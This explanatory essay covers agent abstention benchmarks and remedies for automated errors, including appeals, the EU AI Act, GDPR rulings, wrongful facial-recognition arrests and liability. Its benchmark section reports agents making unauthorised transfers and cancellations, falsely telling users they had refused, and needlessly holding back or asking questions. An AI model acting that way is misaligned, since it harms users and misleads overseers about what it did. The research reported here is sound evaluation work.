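Abstaining matters more when a language model works as an agent, using tools to send emails, move money or change bookings. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent had everything it needed for one task in each pair. For the other, the researchers changed one thing, such as removing a tool or adding a contradiction, so that the agent should refuse or ask. A model passed a pair only if it got both tasks right, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero.

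| | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models had almost the same overall score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was more likely to act wrongly, and Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely to hold back needlessly or fail to finish the job. An organisation that saw only the overall score could not tell which kind of error to expect from each model.

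Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. When the problem came to light during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had given the agent the relevant information.

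Some failures in the test were less serious. In about 18% of the runs where agents should have abstained, they avoided the harmful step but never told the user. Liu and colleagues counted these as failures because the user would not know the job was unfinished. In about 20%, the agent went ahead with the harmful step. The remaining failures, 2.6% of runs, seem the most dangerous because the agent acted and then told the user it had refused.

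The results for successive models partly support Kalai and colleagues' argument. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by abstaining better, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. The test can't show that grading made them worse at abstaining, and companies have since released stronger models than those Liu and colleagues tested.

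Sometimes agents act without any usable instruction. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let the model either act or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 95% of its responses in a simulated online shop, 81% in a simulated household and 37% in a simulated science laboratory. Some of these actions may have been harmless, such as opening a page to look around, but an agent with no task has no way to choose a useful action.

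### Agents that ask needlessly

Some newer models tend towards the opposite error. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,320 problems about choosing flats, scheduling meetings, sharing out objects and matching people. Each problem left something uncertain, but the uncertainty did not always matter. For example, a group choosing a flat may not have said whether it prefers a short commute or a large kitchen. If the same flat is best either way, the model should choose it. If the answer would change the choice, the model should ask. If no flat meets the group's budget, more questions about preferences won't help, and the model should suggest the smallest change that would make a solution possible.

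GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in problems where it should simply have acted. These made up half of all the problems, so it went wrong in about 14% of them and in under 1% of the other half, which needed intervention. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar imbalance, with 468 of its 551 errors in problems where it should have acted.

More detailed instructions reduced these errors. On half of the problems, GPT-6-Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% when the instructions specified exactly what an answer should contain, and to 97.6% when they also required evidence, such as the best choice under each possible preference. To provide that evidence, the model has to check whether asking a question could change what it does. In Horvitz's calculation, too, a question is worth asking because it could change what the system does.

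The two benchmarks gave opposite results partly because they use different models and tasks. The test format may also matter. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, the model chose from a list of responses that included asking, while in *AgentAbstain* it was given a task and tools to complete it.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge a proposed action in 48 office and household computing scenarios, then gave them the same scenarios as jobs to carry out. Every model asked less often when it had to do the job. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of the jobs. The two tests differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show the cause. But a company that tests an agent by asking what it would do may greatly overestimate how often it will check with users.

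Pochampally also measured both errors on a larger set of 156 scenarios. Three computer science students decided whether the agent should act or check first. In one pair of scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up a downloads folder. Moving a file to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is reasonable, but permanently deleting it is riskier.

| Model | Acted when most students would not | Held back when most students would act |
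|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |

These figures partly reflect the students' frequent disagreement about what an agent should do, and other users might judge differently. Rewording a question without changing its meaning also changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points, though the largest change for Claude Opus 4.8 was 4.2 points.

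When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that settled each case, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. All six of their errors were needless questions. This fits Kalai and colleagues' advice to state the confidence target openly. An organisation that wants the model to ask permission before every deletion or payment should say so in the instructions instead of relying on the model's judgement. But written rules can't cover every situation, and the large error rates came from cases without a written rule.

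### Choosing what to ask and whom

An agent that is right to pause can still ask the wrong question. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small model that asked questions on an agent's behalf in simulated customer service. The agent completed 15.4% of tasks without this model and 14.9% with an untrained version of it, which asked 4.2 questions per task. After the researchers trained the model to ask only questions whose answers would reveal what the customer wanted, it asked 1.3 per task and the success rate rose to 17.8%. The gain is small, and the agent still failed most tasks, but the untrained version's extra questions did not help.

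An agent that is missing information should often look it up instead of asking the user. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 steps in similar customer-service tasks where information was missing. In 89.1% of them, the missing information was a fact about the outside world, such as a ticket number or an airline's rules. In the other 10.9%, it was about the user's wishes, such as what a passenger meant by a "later" flight.

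To tell these apart, the researchers had a model propose several interpretations of what the user wanted and predict the next action under each. If the interpretations led to different actions, the agent asked the user. If the next action was uncertain even under a single interpretation, the agent checked the records. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, used a simpler method that needs no training. The agent reports its confidence in its next action separately from its uncertainty about whether the request is complete, and asks only when that uncertainty is high. In tests where half of the requests lacked necessary details, the method generally identified the incomplete ones better than a single confidence score.

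The agent also has to be able to use the answer. In Pochampally's tests, a program replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever an agent stopped to ask. The agents went ahead in 117 of 120 cases after simple requests for permission. They went ahead only a third of the time after questions about timing, such as whether to act now or later, because "yes" did not tell them which to do.

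## Undoing, contesting and paying for mistakes

An agent that asks good questions will still sometimes act on a wrong guess. The harm then depends on whether anyone notices, whether they can reverse the action, and how much damage it does in the meantime.

### How a reversible first step changes the threshold

Odom & Barlow's server permanently deleted suspected spam. Suppose a piece of spam in the inbox costs a firm 1 unit and losing a genuine email costs 99. By the cost rule, the server should delete an email only if the probability that it is spam is at least 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%.

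If the server moves the email to a folder instead, a mistake costs 99 units only when nobody finds the email in time. Let r be the share of misfiled emails that staff recover in time, and suppose each recovery costs 2 units in searching and delay. The average cost of a false positive is then

**r × 2 + (1 − r) × 99.**

If staff recover 90% of misfiled emails, the cost is 11.7 units, and the threshold falls to 11.7 / 12.7, or about 92%. If the server also sends staff a daily list of what it has moved and they recover 99%, the cost is 2.97 units and the threshold is about 75%. The firm can now filter out more spam, although the software's estimates have not changed.

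If nobody opens the folder, r is zero and the threshold goes back to 99%. An undo button justifies acting on weaker evidence only if people use it. A lower threshold sends more genuine emails to the folder, and staff may stop checking it if it fills up too fast. The firm should measure r again after lowering the threshold, for example by planting a few test messages.

Waiting before an irreversible step has a similar effect, but it can prolong the harm when the system is right. An organisation can often avoid this by immediately taking only the steps needed to stop the harm and delaying the rest. When Google's software flagged a father's medical photographs of his son, Google could have blocked the pictures immediately and left his email, contacts and phone number working until someone had investigated.

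### How Amershi and colleagues tested their guidelines

Four of the 18 guidelines by Amershi and colleagues are about limiting harm in this way. The examples come from people who tested the guidelines on real products.

| Guideline | Example |
|---|---|
| Make unwanted help easy to dismiss | A shopping site placed its recommendations where customers could scroll past them |
| Make mistakes easy to correct | A voice assistant displayed the reminder it had created, with a prompt to tap and edit it |
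| Do less when unsure what the user wants | A phone keyboard offered three or four words instead of completing the text itself |
| Explain why the system acted | A navigation app labelled its chosen route as the fastest |

The researchers started with 168 recommendations from companies, articles and academic papers. They grouped and filtered these into 20 guidelines, tried them on 13 products and cut the list to 18. An early version had one guideline about telling users when to take control and another about falling back to a human. They found few examples of either, so they merged both into the guideline about the system doing less when it is unsure.

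They then asked 49 designers, researchers and other specialists in human-computer interaction to examine 20 popular products, including email, music and navigation services. Each person looked for places where one product followed or broke the guidelines. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 responses. In 313 the product followed a guideline, in 277 it broke one, and in 89 it fell in between. In the other 106, the participant thought the guideline did not apply.

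The guideline on explanations was among those that products broke most often. One participant complained that an email service listed the factors behind its ranking of messages but didn't make clear whether they counted equally. Nobody found a social network that followed the guideline to do less when unsure, and one participant noted that this was hard to judge without knowing how the system worked internally.

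The test shows that the guidelines are relevant to many kinds of product and that specialists can mostly understand them. Nobody compared how much users lost to errors with and without a guideline, so the test does not show that following the guidelines reduces harm. The participants, recruited through mailing lists at a large software company, examined products they used themselves rather than systems that had accused them of a crime.

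### Do explanations and appeals help?

Later experiments give reason to be cautious about explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the guidelines, gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

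The people in that experiment were using the AI's advice, but an accused person needs an explanation to know what to dispute. Telling Robodebt recipients "we divided your annual income by 26" would have revealed the mistake to anyone who had worked for half the year. A useful explanation would identify the record behind the decision, its source, and what evidence would change the result. Such explanations seem likely to help, but an experiment on people who review AI advice can't show whether they would help the accused.

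Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) studied appeals from the affected person's perspective in an online experiment on social media moderation. None of their appeal designs made people see the decision as fairer or the system as more accountable than having no appeal. But the experiment measured perceptions, and an appeal can correct a mistake without improving how people see the process. In Michigan, most of the fraud findings that people appealed were not upheld, which is stronger evidence that appeals can help those who manage to use them.

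Many people do not manage to appeal. Suppose a platform wrongly bans 100 people, 40 of them appeal, and 30 of those succeed. If better reviewers raised the success rate from 75% to 90%, six more people would get their accounts back. If a clearer notice doubled the number of appeals and the success rate stayed at 75%, 30 more would. A platform may therefore correct more wrongful bans by helping people appeal than by improving its reviewers.

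### Finding someone who can change the result

In undoing a mistake, speed and authority matter as much as recognising the error. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking on the morning of 16 February 2023, after a face search had pointed to her. The detective on the case saw at once that she was the wrong person, because she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the security video was not.

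The detective told a superior, who instructed her to keep the interview short and ask about an alibi. She phoned the prosecutor's office but reached no one. She told the magistrate, who replied that only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left custody at 7 p.m. and went to hospital with contractions. The detective reached the prosecutor the next morning, but 10 days later another prosecutor told the court he had no information about dropping the case. The charges ended on 7 March, 19 days after the arrest.

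A prosecutor on call with the power to cancel a warrant could have ended the case that day. More evidence would not have ended it any sooner, because the detective was already convinced.

A correction also has to reach every copy of the error. In Florida, a wrongful arrest involving facial recognition cost a man known as Nick $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports that a judge ordered the record of his case expunged, but a police report that should have disappeared remained. An employer or police officer who found that report could treat him as a suspect again. Whoever cancels a decision should know where the organisation has sent it.

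### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, education and public services. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, the company that develops such a system must document and justify the accuracy measures it used, and report the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases, the company may assess its own compliance. Organisations that use the system must follow the instructions and monitor its performance.

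Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

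Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. People can also complain to a regulator, but the Act does not give them a general right to have the decision overturned, so they need to use another law for that, such as the rules on welfare appeals.

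The Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as welfare and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, someone wrongly flagged by a welfare algorithm in December 2026 cannot yet rely on Article 14 or Article 86.

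### Data protection law and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, generally forbids organisations from making solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. They may do so if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

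A company could try to avoid Article 22 by producing only a score and leaving the decision to somebody else. The EU's Court of Justice restricted this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the woman could have been left with no explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender would not have known how the score worked.

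SCHUFA's defence resembles the argument that a human approved every alert. The judgment lets courts look at how much the score influenced the outcome, but it leaves unclear when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender that refuses 95% of applicants with a low score probably does, but one that refuses 60% might not.

In February 2025 the same court decided what an explanation should contain, in a case about an Austrian woman who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract. The company has to explain which of her data it used and how, and cannot just hand over an algorithm or a complicated formula. It may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. If the company says this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator can examine the material and decide what she may see.

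Cofone and Strandburg argue for a similar approach to disclosure in general. They treat organisations that make such decisions as agents of the public, but say these agents may use secrecy to serve themselves. Disclosure can be partial, because an affected person, a regulator and a competitor need different information. A lender could tell an applicant which debt lowered her score without publishing its model.

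Limits on automated decisions may loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it. Britain has already passed a broader change, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It generally allows solely automated decisions unless they use sensitive data such as health records, but people must still be able to contest a significant decision and have a human intervene.

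### Why choosing an accuracy measure is a value judgement

The AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no purely technical test can determine what that level is. In the Act, "accuracy" means how well a system does the job it was built for, given the risks to people, rather than the statistical measure, the share of correct answers. Someone has to choose the measures, decide how to balance them, choose the test data, and set the minimum acceptable level.

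Their example is an app said to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, an app that never flagged a mole could score about as high. Anyone who ranks such apps by accuracy treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary appointment as equally bad.

Once the app's purpose is clear, the choice is partly technical. If the purpose is to find nearly all melanomas, the share of correct answers is the wrong measure, and testing only on light skin would be poor science whatever anyone's values. But someone still has to decide what percentage counts as "nearly all", and each extra cancer the app catches may mean hundreds more people waiting anxiously for a biopsy. Researchers can use statistics to estimate how many, but deciding whether catching the extra cancer justifies those biopsies takes a value judgment.

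European standards bodies are writing a technical standard on accuracy for the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to developers, and later to the enforcement authorities, who will be able to fine companies up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. A developer's written reasons for choosing its measures may then matter more than the accuracy figure.

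### The Osorio ruling

In the United States, courts have mostly dealt with these questions through lawsuits over individual arrests. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports a November 2026 ruling in Kentucky about Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested and jailed on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

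According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence Police Department's policy treated face matches only as leads, and Kilmer did not properly verify the match. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He also argued that Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law. Qualified immunity protects American officials from damages unless they violate a right that earlier law had made clear.

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arresting someone based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and held that the detective, Kilmer, did not have qualified immunity at this stage. The warrant did not protect Kilmer either, because Meredith saw "good reason" to think that a court would have refused it if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

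The ruling does not settle whether Kilmer is liable. At this stage a judge generally assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so Osorio still has to prove that the detective had nothing beyond the match. The amount of any damages is also undecided, a higher court may disagree, and the decision does not bind judges elsewhere.

The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. Woodruff lost her lawsuit in August 2025, but her case differed in one important way, because the carjacking victim had picked her photograph from a line-up. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the judge also found that the detective had not immediately known of evidence that would rule Woodruff out. Her lawyer, who planned to appeal, said the police should have kept investigating.

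The victim's choice was real evidence, since he had spent hours with the suspect. But he thought the suspect might have drugged him, and the photograph of Woodruff was eight years old. An investigator had chosen Woodruff from 73 candidates returned by the face search, so the line-up was likely to include someone who resembled the suspect. If courts accept such a line-up as corroboration, police can meet the standard in the Osorio ruling and still arrest a lookalike.

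### How compensation changes an organisation's calculation

An organisation that has to pay for its errors has a reason to consider harm that would otherwise fall only on other people. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* reports that Dillon, whom police in Jacksonville Beach wrongly accused of trying to entice a child, wants damages for emotional distress, a damaged reputation, lost income, bond costs and legal fees. If he wins, the police will have to pay for losses that never appeared in their budget. The students arrested at Kenwood are also trying to make a software company and a school system pay for the harm they suffered.

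Compensation has this effect only if enough victims receive enough money. Detroit settled one man's case for $110,000 (Kamani, 2026, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*). As a hypothetical example, if each wrongful arrest did $200,000 of harm and only a quarter of victims received compensation, averaging that same amount, a wrongful arrest would cost the city $27,500 on average, about 14% of the harm.

Now suppose one face match in 100 leads to a wrongful arrest, and checking bank or phone records, at $500 per match, would prevent it. Without the check, the average harm per match is $2,000, so the check is worth its cost. But the city expects to pay only $275 per match, so it saves money by skipping the check. If half the victims were compensated instead of a quarter, the city would expect to pay $550 per match, and the check would save it money.

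The person who makes the mistake may also pay nothing. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against American police officers. The threat of damages therefore mainly influences the city, and it affects a detective only if the city changes its rules, training or discipline.

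Detroit changed its rules, but slowly. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes how police held Robert Williams for 30 hours in January 2020 over stolen watches. The person who picked him from a line-up had not been in the shop and had only watched the same poor-quality video that police used for the face search. The ACLU, which represented Williams, says the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time. Williams sued in April 2021, and his case was still open when police arrested Woodruff almost two years later.

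In the June 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, train officers in the risks of facial recognition, and audit every case since 2017 in which it had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. Unlike the payment, the audit could help people who never sued, including some who do not know that a face search led police to them.

In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongly refused loan or a false accusation of fraud if the only loss is financial. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault by AI companies easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

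### Does liability encourage the opposite error?

The main objection is that people can usually sue over one kind of error more easily than the other. An innocent person whom police arrest after a face match has a claim, but the next victim of a criminal they failed to identify usually does not, and may never learn that a search could have found the criminal. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court rejected even the claim of a mother whose husband killed their three daughters after police failed to enforce a restraining order. If a police force pays for false positives but not for misses, it may set its match threshold too high or abandon a useful system.

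Evidence from medicine suggests that liability can also distort decisions in the other direction. Doctors have more reason to fear a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis than over an unnecessary test. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) found that in states that limited malpractice claims, hospital spending on elderly Americans with serious heart disease fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications, which suggests that some of the care had protected doctors more than patients.

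One reply is to make organisations liable for both kinds of error where possible. Omnilert faces lawsuits over the false alarm at Kenwood and over the gun its software missed at Antioch, so it cannot escape liability just by moving its threshold. This does not work for the police if the law gives victims of missed criminals no claim against them.

Another approach is to attach liability to the missing safeguard instead of the error. Under the reasoning in the Osorio ruling, police may still search a database and follow up a match, but they risk damages if they arrest someone without finding anything to support the match. A force that checks bank records before each arrest can keep the technology and avoid most of the liability. The drawback is that it will lose some cases in which the match was right but nobody could corroborate it.

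Some systems should be abandoned. If software saves an agency money only because the agency doesn't compensate the innocent people harmed by its mistakes, the agency is right to stop using it once it has to compensate them. The objection is stronger for a system that mostly benefits people who do not pay for it, such as a screening tool that saves patients' lives but exposes its maker to ruinous claims.

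American vaccine makers had that problem in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove several out of the market and threatened supplies. In 1986 Congress created a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for it. A similar fund for errors by medical AI could pay patients faster than a lawsuit and keep useful products on sale. But if every company paid the same tax, a careless one would save nothing by improving its software, so contributions should rise with a company's record of harmful errors.
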